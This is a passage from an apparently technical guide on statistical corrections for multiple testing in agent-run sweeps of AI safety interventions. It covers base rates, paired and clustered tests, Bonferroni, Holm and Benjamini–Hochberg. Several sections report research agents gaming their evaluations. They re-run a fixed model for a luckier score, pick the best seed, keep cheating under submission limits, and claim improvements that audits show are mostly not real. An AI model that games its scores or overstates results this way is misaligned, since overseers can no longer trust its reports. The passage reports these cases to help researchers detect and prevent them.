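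Success also becomes rarer as the baseline improves. In Buteau's *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi*, Kohavi calls Bing, where about 85% of ideas failed, "a much more optimized domain". *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise predicts that most challengers to a well-tested default will have no effect. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, saw this within a single project. Their agent tested about 100 changes to an image-recognition model over ten weeks. One early change produced roughly 80% of the total gain on a small benchmark, and the agent later made little progress over dozens of changes. Gains resumed after the researchers gave it access to the literature and changed its instructions in several other ways. If the share of changes that really work falls from 10% to 1% during a sweep, the share of discoveries that are false rises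 from 34% to 85% at the same cut-off.

Publication biases the record in the other direction, because researchers tend to publish methods that worked for them and leave out the ones that failed. Nearly all the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested came with a published claim of improvement. An agent's raw proposals haven't been filtered this way, so the share that work is probably lower than the share of published methods that survive a re-test.

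Near-duplicates distort the base rate, just as they distort the FDR, because the rate per candidate can be far from the rate per distinct idea. Jansen and colleagues found that most of CodeScientist's ideas were very similar to each other, and that many duplicates remained after automatic filtering.

### Measuring the base rate by retesting

None of this evidence gives a good base rate for safety interventions. The August study by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it checked only the top method for each failure on an unseen benchmark, and the best of about 150 methods is very weak evidence about the rest. A team without its own estimate should calculate the share of discoveries that would be false at several base rates, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and see whether its decision would change.

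A team can estimate its own base rate by retesting a random sample of everything the agents tried, including candidates that scored badly. Suppose the team in the example draws 100 of its 2,000 candidates and runs each on 5,000 new test items. The standard error falls to about 0.63 points, so a cut-off of 2 points separates null candidates from real ones almost perfectly. On average, five of the 100 will be real. If the team finds exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the expected false share in the original sweep is between 31% and 78%.

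That range is wide, even though the retest used 500,000 item evaluations, a quarter of the number used in the sweep. Retesting 400 candidates in the same way would take as many evaluations as the sweep and would narrow the estimate of the false share to between about 41% and 64%.

The team could instead spread the 500,000 evaluations over 500 candidates, with 1,000 new items each. Some null candidates would then pass the retest by luck, so the team has to correct for them. If r is the share of retested candidates that pass, the estimated base rate is

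b = (r − α) / (power − α).

Kohavi gives an equivalent formula in a comment on the online copy of *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. In the example, r would be about 9.15%, which gives a base rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the 100 longer retests, but only if the team knows the power. If the power were 50% and the team assumed 88%, it would estimate a base rate of 2.7% instead of 5%. Longer retests of fewer candidates also take less compute if each candidate must be retrained, which it should be when training results depend partly on chance.

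True gains won't all be exactly 0 or 4 points, so the team should decide beforehand on the smallest gain that counts as real. It should sample the early and late parts of the sweep separately, because the rate of real gains may have fallen during the sweep. If it wants a rate per idea, it can group near-duplicates and draw one candidate from each group.

Retesting only the accepted candidates would take less compute and would still show what share of them are false discoveries. It would not show how many real improvements the cut-off missed, or how good the agents' next proposals are likely to be. Empirical Bayes methods can also estimate the share of null candidates from the sweep's own scores, but a random retest uses new items that the agents could not have adapted to.

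## Setting up each test and counting the tests

Every correction for multiple testing starts from a list of p-values and a count of the tests that produced them. The correction can't repair the result if the tests address the wrong question or the count omits some of them. A team therefore has to decide before the sweep what question each test will address and which tests it will count.

### Checkpoints and recipes

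A sweep can support two claims about a candidate: that a particular trained model, called a checkpoint, fails less often than the baseline, and that the recipe behind it tends to produce models that fail less often. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training, including the base model, data, settings and software, except the random draw. A checkpoint is one sample from a recipe. Training again with a new random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a different checkpoint.

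The checkpoint claim is enough if the team will deploy that exact model. A team that wants to use the method on its next model needs the recipe claim.

Runs of the same recipe can differ a lot. Choi and colleagues ran 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times each. One recipe trained a detector of made-up answers. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were near chance. Someone who trained three models with that recipe would see no failures about half the time. The researchers also checked the documentation of 300 published models and found results from more than one training run for only three.

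Safety metrics vary between runs too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to models built from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two safety-training seeds for each resulting model. They measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on the 150 models. The dataset explained 49% of the variance, the pretraining seed 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. About half of the variance therefore came from chance in training, though these estimates are rough and the models were small. A team that changes only the safety training of one fixed base model would face only the variance from the safety-training seed.

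Suppose that the baseline in the running example is a fixed model, and that new training seeds change a candidate's true gain with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances add, so the measured gain from a single run varies around the recipe's average gain by

√(2² + 1.41²) ≈ 2.45 points.

A null recipe would now clear the 2.3-point cut-off 17% of the time instead of 5%, and the sweep would accept about 325 null recipes instead of 95. Testing each checkpoint on 100,000 items would make this worse, because the cut-off would fall to 0.23 points and about 45% of null recipes would pass. Nearly half of their checkpoints really would beat the baseline by that much, even though the recipes themselves are no better.

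The 2-point figure for seed variation is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark.

Supporting the recipe claim requires repeated training runs. With K runs per recipe on the same items, the standard error of the average gain is at most √(2²/K + 1.41²), or about 1.67 points for five runs. A test at the 0.05 level that accounts for seed variation would detect a 4-point gain about 77% of the time with five runs and about half the time with one. If the team has to estimate the seed variation from those five runs alone, the test needs a higher cut-off and has less power.

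The number of seeds per test varies. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, where each record must hold on average over eight seeds. In the August study, Chen and colleagues trained each human-proposed idea with three seeds, but the agents submitted one trained model per method. A single model's score supports only a claim about that checkpoint. The evidence for the selected recipes is stronger because the researchers also used them to train larger models, and the gains persisted.

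At half a GPU-hour per run, five runs for each of 2,000 candidates would take 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,000 for one run each. Testing checkpoints in the sweep and retraining only the candidates that pass takes less compute than running every candidate five times.

Even a good recipe doesn't show that the underlying idea is good, because another programmer might implement the idea differently. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selected programs with fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 data-classification tasks. The selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher, though in one analysis a single task accounted for almost all of the difference.

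### The sign test for paired items

The candidate and the baseline answer the same 1,000 items, so the test should compare them item by item. Suppose the baseline passes 700 items and the candidate 740.

| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate passes | 620 | 120 |
| Candidate fails | 80 | 180 |

The two agree on 800 items, which carry no information about which of them is better. If the candidate is null, each of the other 200 items is equally likely to favour either side, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of at least 120 heads in 200 tosses:

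p = [C(200, 120) + C(200, 121) + … + C(200, 200)] / 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0028,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 200. The candidate easily passes at the 0.05 level. This is the exact sign test, also known as the exact form of McNemar's test, which Krishnamachari recommends for two models' predictions on the same test set.

The 2.3-point cut-off comes from a normal approximation. The exact test is slightly stricter because the counts are whole numbers. With 200 disagreements, a split of 112 to 88 has a p-value just above 0.05, so the candidate needs at least 113, a gain of 2.6 points.

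If the team ignored the pairing and treated 740 and 700 as results from two separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error would rise from 1.4 to 2.0 points and the p-value would rise to about 0.023. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons because they cancel noise that both models share. For example, an unusually hard item lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged.

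Models that sample their answers can also pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks, concluded that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be this kind of noise, and recommended several attempts per task. The team can then average the attempts on each item and test the average difference. Extra attempts by one checkpoint do not replace extra training runs.

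### Items that come in clusters

The sign test assumes that the items are independent. Many safety benchmarks break this assumption because they generate several items from one template or scenario. Suppose the 1,000 items are 100 scenarios with ten rewordings each. If all ten versions of a scenario always gave the same result, the team would have only 100 independent observations. The 120 to 80 split would become 12 scenarios against 8, and the p-value would be 0.25.

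The versions usually agree only partly. If the scores of two items from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises to about 2.4 points and the p-value to about 0.046.

A clustered standard error makes this adjustment without assuming a particular correlation. Let S be the sum, over the items in one scenario, of each item's score minus the overall average. Then

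clustered standard error = √(sum of S² over all scenarios) / number of items.

If errors within a scenario tend to have the same sign, they add up before the squaring and make the result larger. The estimate is unreliable with only a handful of scenarios. Chen and colleagues applied the same principle when they chose benchmarks, requiring at least 25 independently graded units and counting the scenarios behind a template-generated set instead of its expanded rows.

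### Which tests belong to the family

The family should include every test that could have led the team to accept a candidate if the result had been favourable. Agents generate many such tests that never appear on a leaderboard.

Hyperparameter variants are the most common case. If an agent tries each method at three learning rates and reports the best result, a null method has three chances to pass. If the three results are independent, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 14%, and the 1,900 null candidates in the example would produce about 271 false acceptances. The leaderboard would still show 2,000 methods, although the agent had run 6,000 tests. Extra metrics and subgroups, such as separate categories of harmful request, add chances in the same way.

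A run that the agent abandoned after seeing a score still counts as a test. The simplest way to keep it in the family of tests is to give it a p-value of 1, which can never lead to acceptance. A run that crashed before producing a score had no chance to pass by luck, but the team should still record it. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write down the rules for excluding runs in advance, never to exclude a run because of its result, and to treat frequent crashes as a finding about the method.

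Tuning on separate data doesn't add to the family of tests. If the agent chooses among three learning rates on its own validation items and sends only the chosen model to the test set, that counts as one test. Near-copies of a method each count as a separate test, even though their results are correlated.

### Re-runs, early stopping and lucky seeds

Scoring the same model again also counts as a new test. Scoring one null model 20 times independently at the 0.05 level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive, the same as testing 20 independent null candidates once each.

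The scorings are independent only if all of the luck is new each time, for example because the evaluator draws new items. If the items stay the same and only the sampled answers and the grading vary, some of the luck carries over. If half of the variance is new each time, the chance is about 34%. If the scoring is deterministic, repeating it gives the same result, so the chance stays at 5%.

In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent re-ran the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The re-runs did little damage, since only one reached the top three for its alignment failure, and its method already worked well. They would have mattered more in a sweep where the real gains were only a few points. The monitor may have missed some.

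Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study the same problem in open contests where each accepted improvement becomes the new baseline. When they accepted any measured gain from one training run of the baseline and one of the changed version, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20. They also describe a circuit-optimisation contest in which the test inputs depended on the submission, so contestants could make a meaningless change to get new inputs and check the result privately. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 were meaningless changes of this kind. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission, from a source of randomness that contestants can't search.

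Rules that look strict can still let many null changes through. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a change immediately if its gain exceeds two standard deviations of the noise in a single run. If the gain is positive but smaller, the change must beat the current best again with a second seed. The difference between two runs is noisier than either run, so a null change would clear the first threshold about 8% of the time. Counting those accepted on the second seed, about a third of null changes would pass if the current best had an ordinary score from one run. The true rate is probably lower, because the current best usually had some luck, which makes it harder to beat.

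Stopping early is another way to get extra chances. If an agent calculates the p-value after every 100 items and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, a null candidate would pass about 17% of the time over ten looks. If the agent could keep adding items forever, every null candidate would eventually pass. An ordinary p-value is therefore valid only if the team fixes the number of items in advance.

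Picking the best training seed can produce a better checkpoint even when the recipe has no effect. One agent in the April study by Wen and colleagues picked the best seed generation after generation. With the seed variation assumed above, the best of ten checkpoints from a null recipe would show an average gain of about 3.8 points, nearly as much as a real candidate in the example. About 2.5 of those points would be a true advantage of that checkpoint, and the rest would be luck on the test items. A team may reasonably deploy the best of ten checkpoints after testing it on new items, but its score provides almost no evidence about the recipe.

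Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, classify choosing a seed by its score as reward hacking. This classification is right when a team is making a claim about a recipe, but too strict when the team wants only one good checkpoint and tests it again.

Limiting how many submissions agents can make is a weak defence against cheating. Wen and colleagues found that this suppressed cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

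### A minimal log

A team can count the tests reliably only if the software that scores the models also keeps the records, because an agent's own summary is a poor basis for the count. Shi and colleagues audited 119 research runs by agents, checking the claimed improvements against the logged results, and found that only 16% to 29% of them were real.

| Entry | When to record it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
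| Method identifier, shared by all seeds and re-runs | Before scoring | Links repeated attempts to one method |
| Hypothesis, metric, number of items and seeds, and cut-off | Before scoring | Prevents the agent from changing the claim afterwards |
| Exact code, data, settings and seed | Before scoring | Shows what the score belongs to |
| Every score, with the result on each item | After every scoring | Keeps failures and allows paired tests |
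| Accepted, rejected, abandoned or crashed | At the end | Keeps the family complete |

The August study had much of this in place. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, data and settings. The system froze the paper under a permanent identifier before anyone saw a result, and it approved only the exact code that the agent had submitted. The papers contained no predicted outcome, so they didn't set the standard for success, which came from the shared scoring formula. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) also records a prediction for each experiment on a card that the agent can't change later.

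*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simpler version for a single agent. The agent saves its code before scoring it each time, logs a row in the same format whether it keeps or discards the change, and can't edit the scoring program. Wen and colleagues stored their logs outside the agents' workspaces so the agents couldn't delete them by accident.

If the method identifier depends on the code alone, renaming a variable makes the same method count as a new one. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) compares configurations with the seed removed, so ten seeds of one configuration count as one method.

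The team can then use the log to count the tests in the family. Suppose the agents scored 1,800 of the 2,000 methods once and the other 200 three times each. If a method could pass on its best score, the family contains 2,400 tests. If the team decided in advance to average the repeated scores and run one test per method, it contains 2,000.

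## Correcting a finished batch and what it costs in power

A complete log gives the team a p-value for every test and a reliable count of the tests. The team can then replace the usual 0.05 cut-off with a stricter one that accounts for that count. Of the three standard corrections, Bonferroni and Holm limit the FWER, and Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) limits the FDR. Bonferroni needs only the number of tests, but Holm and BH need every p-value, so they cannot be applied until the sweep is over. Zrnic (2019), in *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation*, calls BH the long-standing default among FDR methods, but points out that waiting for every p-value is inconvenient for organisations that never stop testing.

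### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the error limit α by the number of tests, m, and accepts every candidate with a p-value at or below α/m. With 2,000 tests and a 5% limit, the cut-off is 0.000025.

It works because of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If m₀ of the candidates are null, each has a probability of at most α/m of passing, so

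FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

This holds however the tests depend on each other, so people use Bonferroni when they know nothing about that dependence.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on this without weakening error control. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and accepts only the candidates before that point.

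The FWER stays at or below α even though the cut-offs get looser along the list. When the team reaches the first null candidate, only real candidates have come before it. The family has m − m₀ of those, so at least m₀ candidates are left, counting this one, and the cut-off is at most α/m₀. The team can therefore make a false acceptance only if at least one null candidate has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀, which is α.

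In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four hypotheses are null, four effects are very large (six standard errors) and two are moderate (three standard errors). Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time. Holm's procedure does better because once the team has accepted the four very large effects, it corrects for six tests instead of ten. If a family has few large effects, the two procedures give nearly the same result.

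Holm's procedure accepts everything that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, and Holm argued that it should always replace Bonferroni for testing. But it doesn't produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni, so a team that wants intervals for all its candidates gains nothing from it. In *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, Aickin and Gensler (1996) suggested that public health researchers had neglected the procedure because it was described in terms of rejected hypotheses rather than p-values.

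### Benjamini–Hochberg

For BH, the team chooses an FDR limit q and sorts the p-values in the same way. It then finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most i × q/m and accepts every candidate from rank 1 to i, even any whose p-value is above the cut-off for its own rank.

The rule relies on an estimate of the number of false acceptances. If the team accepts every p-value at or below some cut-off t, null candidates will contribute at most m × t acceptances on average. If the team accepts R candidates in total at that cut-off, m × t / R is a slightly pessimistic estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure is the same as choosing the cut-off that accepts the most candidates while keeping this estimate at or below q.

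That isn't yet a proof, because the team chooses t after looking at the data. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the result by induction on the number of tests, but there is a shorter argument for independent tests. Take one null candidate, change its p-value to zero, and let K be the number of candidates that BH would then accept. K depends only on the other p-values, so it is independent of this candidate's real p-value. With the real p-value restored, BH accepts the candidate only if that p-value is at most K × q/m, and in that case the accepted list has exactly K members. The candidate therefore adds 1/K to the FDP with probability K × q/m, which is q/m on average. Adding this up over the m₀ null candidates gives

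FDR = m₀ × q/m ≤ q.

In the running example, where 95% of candidates are null, BH at 10% has an actual FDR of 9.5%. Independence is a strong assumption for candidates that share test items and a baseline, and without it the FDR guarantee may not hold.

### Ten p-values by hand

Suppose a small sweep produces ten p-values and the team sets both α and q at 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | BH cut-off |
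| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

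Bonferroni accepts two candidates, because the third p-value, 0.006, is just above the threshold of 0.005. Holm accepts three, because its threshold for the third p-value is 0.05/8, or 0.00625. It stops there because the fourth p-value, 0.012, is above the next threshold, 0.0071.

BH accepts six candidates. Moving up from the bottom of the list, we reach the first p-value within its cut-off at rank 6. The candidate at rank 5 misses its own cut-off (0.028 against 0.025), but BH accepts it anyway because including the sixth candidate lowers the expected proportion of false acceptances. With a cut-off of 0.028, ten null candidates would produce 0.28 acceptances on average, which is 5.6% of the five accepted. Raising the cut-off to 0.029 barely changes the expected number of false acceptances but adds a sixth candidate, and 0.29 out of six is 4.8%.

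Whether BH accepts a candidate depends on the whole batch. If the agents ran ten more candidates and all of them clearly failed, every BH cut-off would halve and only three candidates would be accepted instead of six. A team that had already announced the six would have to withdraw three of them.

A team can adjust the p-values instead of the cut-off and compare them all with 0.05, as Aickin and Gensler recommend for Holm. The candidate at rank 3 has adjusted p-values of 0.060 under Bonferroni (10 × 0.006), 0.048 under Holm (8 × 0.006) and 0.020 under BH (10 × 0.006 / 3). To keep the adjusted values in order, a Holm value can't be lower than the one before it, and a BH value can't be higher than the one after it. Publishing adjusted values lets readers apply their own limit.

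### The running example after correction

The table below shows the results of applying the procedures to the 2,000 candidates, each tested on 1,000 items. The measured gain of a real candidate averages 2.84 standard errors. The counts are averages and assume independent tests.

| Procedure | p-value cut-off | Measured gain needed | Real candidates accepted (of 100) | Null candidates accepted (of 1,900) |
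| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction, 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.3 points | 88 | 95 |
| BH at 10% | about 0.003 | 3.9 points | 54 | 5 to 6 |
| BH at 5% | about 0.001 | 4.3 points | 41 | 2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.000025 | 5.7 points | 11 | 0.05 |

BH at 10% removes about 94% of the false acceptances and loses about 39% of the real improvements that the uncorrected test found. Bonferroni removes nearly all the false acceptances, but its cut-off of 5.7 points is above the true gain of 4 points, so a real improvement passes only if luck adds at least 1.7 points to its score. Holm barely improves on Bonferroni. After 11 acceptances, its divisor has fallen only from 2,000 to 1,989, which would add one more real improvement about once in 40 sweeps.

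In exchange for about two false acceptances, BH at 5% finds almost four times as many real improvements as Bonferroni.

A team that needs only one safeguard would still have a better than 99.9% chance of finding one with Bonferroni, because the sweep contains 100 real candidates. If it contained only five, Bonferroni would miss all of them more than half the time, and the team would need a larger test set.

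### The price in test items

A larger test set can restore the lost power. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the average gain of a real candidate, measured in standard errors, grows with that square root. For 80% power, this average has to be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. If the cut-off is z standard errors, the number of items needed is

n = variance × (z + 0.84)² / gain² = 0.1984 × (z + 0.84)² / 0.04² = 124 × (z + 0.84)².

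A single test at the 0.05 level has a critical value of z = 1.645 and needs about 770 items. BH at 10% has a critical value of z ≈ 2.62 when its power is 80%, and needs about 1,480 items. Bonferroni has a critical value of z ≈ 4.06 and needs about 2,970. BH therefore needs about 1.9 times as much data as the single test, and Bonferroni about 3.9 times as much. For the whole sweep, Bonferroni would need 5.9 million item evaluations instead of 2 million. The team can avoid much of that increase by screening on a small set of items and running the larger test only on the candidates that pass.

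The number of tests affects the two procedures very differently. The table keeps the share of real candidates at 5%.

| Candidates | Bonferroni cut-off (standard errors) | Items needed, Bonferroni at 5% | Items needed, BH at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3.48 | 2,320 | 1,480 |
| 2,000 | 4.06 | 2,970 | 1,480 |
| 20,000 | 4.56 | 3,620 | 1,480 |
| 200,000 | 5.03 | 4,270 | 1,480 |
| 2,000,000 | 5.45 | 4,910 | 1,480 |

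Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 650 items to the Bonferroni requirement. The reason is that the tail of the normal distribution falls off extremely fast, roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to α/m and solving for z gives

z ≈ √(2 ln(m/α)),

which for large m grows like √(2 ln m). The approximation is a little high (4.6 for 2,000 tests, when the exact value is 4.06), but it has the right shape. The number of items depends on the square of z, so it grows with the logarithm of m. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 candidates takes about 22% more items per candidate. Scoring ten times as many candidates is still expensive, of course, and the total number of evaluations rises about twelvefold.

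In their genetics paper *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) found that, for two-sided tests at 80% power, going from one test to ten requires 70% more data, while going from one million to ten million requires only 13% more. They call this "reassuring", and it is for a team that can enlarge its test set. But if the team has to stay at 1,000 items, going from 2,000 to 20,000 candidates cuts the share of real improvements that Bonferroni finds from 11% to about 4%.

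### Why BH depends on the share of real candidates

The last column of the table never changes because BH compares expected false acceptances with total acceptances, and both grow in proportion to the sweep. Let b be the base rate and u the p-value cut-off at which BH settles in a large family. The estimated false share at that cut-off equals q, so

u / [(1 − b)u + b × power] = q, which gives u = q × b × power / [1 − q(1 − b)].

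This limiting cut-off does not depend on the number of candidates. Roeder and Wasserman (2009) describe the same cut-off in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* and note that it always lies between Bonferroni's α/m and the uncorrected α. When half the candidates are real, BH at 10% needs only about 820 items for 80% power, hardly more than a single test needs. It needs about 1,280 when 10% are real and about 1,950 when 1% are. Roeder and Wasserman point out that BH has little more power than Bonferroni in genome studies, where nearly every hypothesis is null.

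Under BH, running more candidates therefore loses little power only if the new ones are as likely to be real improvements as the old ones. Suppose the agents run out of ideas after 2,000 candidates and then produce 18,000 that do nothing. The base rate falls to 0.5%, and with 1,000 items BH at 10% finds about 20 of the 100 real improvements instead of 54. A team can lose most of its discoveries by letting a sweep run too long, even if it applies every correction properly.

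Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations show the same dependence on the share of real effects. With four hypotheses, two of them null, Bonferroni detected 62% of the real effects on average and BH detected 70%. With 32 hypotheses, none of them null, Bonferroni detected 42% and BH detected 65%.

### Padding the family

Hopeless candidates make BH stricter. Suppose the example had 2,000 more runs that either broke the model so badly that their p-values are close to 1, or were abandoned by the agents and correctly recorded with a p-value of 1. The family doubles to 4,000, and every cut-off becomes i × q/4,000. These are the same cut-offs BH at 5% would use on the original family, so the team finds 41 real improvements instead of 54. The team can't fix this by deleting the failures after seeing their test scores, but it can screen candidates on separate validation items to keep bad ones from reaching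 the test set.

Obvious successes have the opposite effect, which is more dangerous because the accepted list still looks good. Suppose the agents add 200 variants of a method already known to work, all with p-values near zero. These raise the BH cut-off for everything else from about 0.003 to 0.014. At a 10% limit, the team now accepts the 200 variants and about 100 other candidates, of which 26 are null. The false share of the whole list is 8.6%, which is within the 10% limit. But the team already knew that the 200 variants worked, and 26% of its new findings are false.

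Holm's procedure doesn't have this problem. After accepting the 200 variants, the team compares the other 2,000 candidates with the same cut-offs it would have used if it had tested only those 2,000.

Benjamini and Hochberg's main example is sensitive to this effect. They reanalysed a trial in 421 heart-attack patients that compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes after the start of treatment. The published paper claimed a substantial reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. Under Bonferroni, only three of the 15 results are significant, and they concern allergic reactions and bleeding. Under BH at 5%, the reduction in deaths is also significant, because 0.0095 is the fourth-smallest p-value and is below 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013.

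The fourth result passes only because the other three are in the family. If the researchers had treated allergic reactions and bleeding as a separate question, 12 p-values would remain, the smallest would be 0.0095, and BH would accept none of them. Neither choice of family is obviously wrong, so it is better to fix the family before the results arrive. In a sweep, known methods and their variants belong in a separate family, so that one error limit covers the new ideas alone.

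### Weighting by plausibility

Some candidates look more promising than others before anyone tests them, and weighting lets a team use that judgement while keeping the error guarantee. The team gives each candidate a weight of zero or more, with the weights averaging 1, and runs BH on the p-values divided by their weights. A weight of 6 makes a candidate's cut-off six times as generous, while the cut-offs for the others become slightly stricter. The team can never accept a candidate with a weight of zero. *False discovery control with p-value weighting* (Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman, 2006) introduced this form of BH.

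Suppose the team in the example picks 100 favourites from the 2,000 proposals and gives each a weight of 6, which leaves about 0.74 for each of the others. If 30 of the favourites are real, BH at 10% finds about 59 real improvements instead of 54. If the team picks no better than chance, so that only five are real, it finds about 50. Spreading the extra weight over more favourites is riskier. With a weight of 2.5 on 500 favourites and 0.5 on the rest, the team would find about 58 if the favourites included 60 of the real candidates, but only 49 if they were no better than average.

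This agrees with Roeder and Wasserman's analysis of weighted Bonferroni, which shows that a few large weights, with the rest close to 1, can greatly increase power when they are right and reduce it very little when they are wrong. With the same 100 favourites, weighted Bonferroni would find 13 or 14 real improvements if 30 favourites were real and 10 or 11 if only five were, compared with 11 without weights.

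Weights can also reflect importance. Holm's paper includes a weighted version of its procedure for this purpose. A team could use it to give more of its error limit to candidates that would be cheap to deploy or would fix a serious failure. The tests of those candidates would then have more power, even if the candidates are no more likely to work than the others.

The team has to set the weights without using the test results. *A Unified Multiple Testing Framework based on rho-values* (2023) states the original guarantee for p-values that are independent of each other and weights that, given which candidates are null, are independent of the p-values. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) extends its error bounds for BH to the weighted version, provided the weights are fixed before anyone inspects the test statistics. An agent can rate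 its own proposals, and the *Rehearse* experiments suggested that such ratings may well be informative. But the agent has to log each rating before scoring, and a rating that draws on earlier scores from the same test set violates the condition on the weights.

Other methods learn the weights from the batch itself, using information such as which agent made the proposal, and split the data so that no candidate influences its own weight. These methods need many tests. *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* compared one of them, independent hypothesis weighting, with plain BH in simulations and found no clear gain in power with fewer than several thousand tests. A sweep of 2,000 is probably too small, so a few fixed weights are the better choice.

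### Simulations on small evaluations

The calculations so far use a normal approximation and a large test set. Many language model evaluations have fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo ran simulations to test how corrections perform at that scale. The results determined the defaults in evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations.

Each simulated evaluation compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 alternatives, such as models or prompts, on the same 15 to 1,000 items. The scores were pass/fail results, numbers between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. They came from distributions of many shapes, including some that produced nearly all passes or nearly all failures. Arawjo ran each combination of settings 500 times, tested every pair of alternatives, and compared 11 ways of handling the p-values.

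One of these, max-T, uses the correlation between tests. It resamples the data to estimate how large the largest test statistic would be by chance, and sets a common cut-off from that estimate. If the tests are strongly correlated, the largest statistic is usually smaller than for independent tests, so the cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's.

The error rate in the table is the FWER, with a target of 5%. Power is the share of simulations in which the best alternative was significantly different from every other one. The last row uses real benchmark results for three or five models, with 10 to 100 items.

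| Scores | Holm: error, power | BH: error, power | max-T: error, power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail | 2.3%, 21.9% | 2.5%, 26.0% | 3.5%, 21.9% |
| Numbers from 0 to 1 | 3.1%, 40.5% | 3.5%, 45.5% | 4.0%, 40.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 2.9%, 39.4% | 3.2%, 44.4% | 4.3%, 39.5% |
| Pass/fail, real results | 2.0%, 13.4% | 2.1%, 15.3% | 4.2%, 12.7% |

On simulated data, BH found the best alternative 4 to 5 percentage points more often than Holm, and Holm found it about 1 percentage point more often than Bonferroni. BH's error rate was nearly as low as Holm's, but Arawjo measured error rates with no true differences between the alternatives, in which case the FDR and the FWER are the same. If some alternatives really differed, BH could make false acceptances much more often, so this result doesn't show that BH controls the FWER. Arawjo includes BH for reference only.

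Holm's error rate was well below the permitted 5%, so the method gave up power unnecessarily. One cause is correlation, since tests that share an alternative tend to be wrong together and the union bound counts those errors separately. On pass/fail data, Holm's error rate fell from 2.9% with three alternatives to 1.8% with 20. Another cause is small samples, and the rate was only 0.2% with 15 pass/fail items. Max-T's error rate was closer to 5%, but it had no more power than Holm on average. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf, a step-down version of max-T, for evaluations with at least 30 items. Romano–Wolf found the best alternative about 1 percentage point more often than Holm or max-T.

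The power figures from these simulations can't be applied to a sweep, because twenty alternatives produce 190 comparisons rather than 2,000, and beating every rival is harder than beating one baseline. BH does rank above Holm in both the simulations and the running example.

The resampling methods sometimes made too many errors when one outcome was very rare. On the real results, max-T's error rate reached 7.8% with ten items. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm for comparisons between pairs, if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. This warning applies to safety evaluations, which often produce such data because a good model may fail on only a few items.

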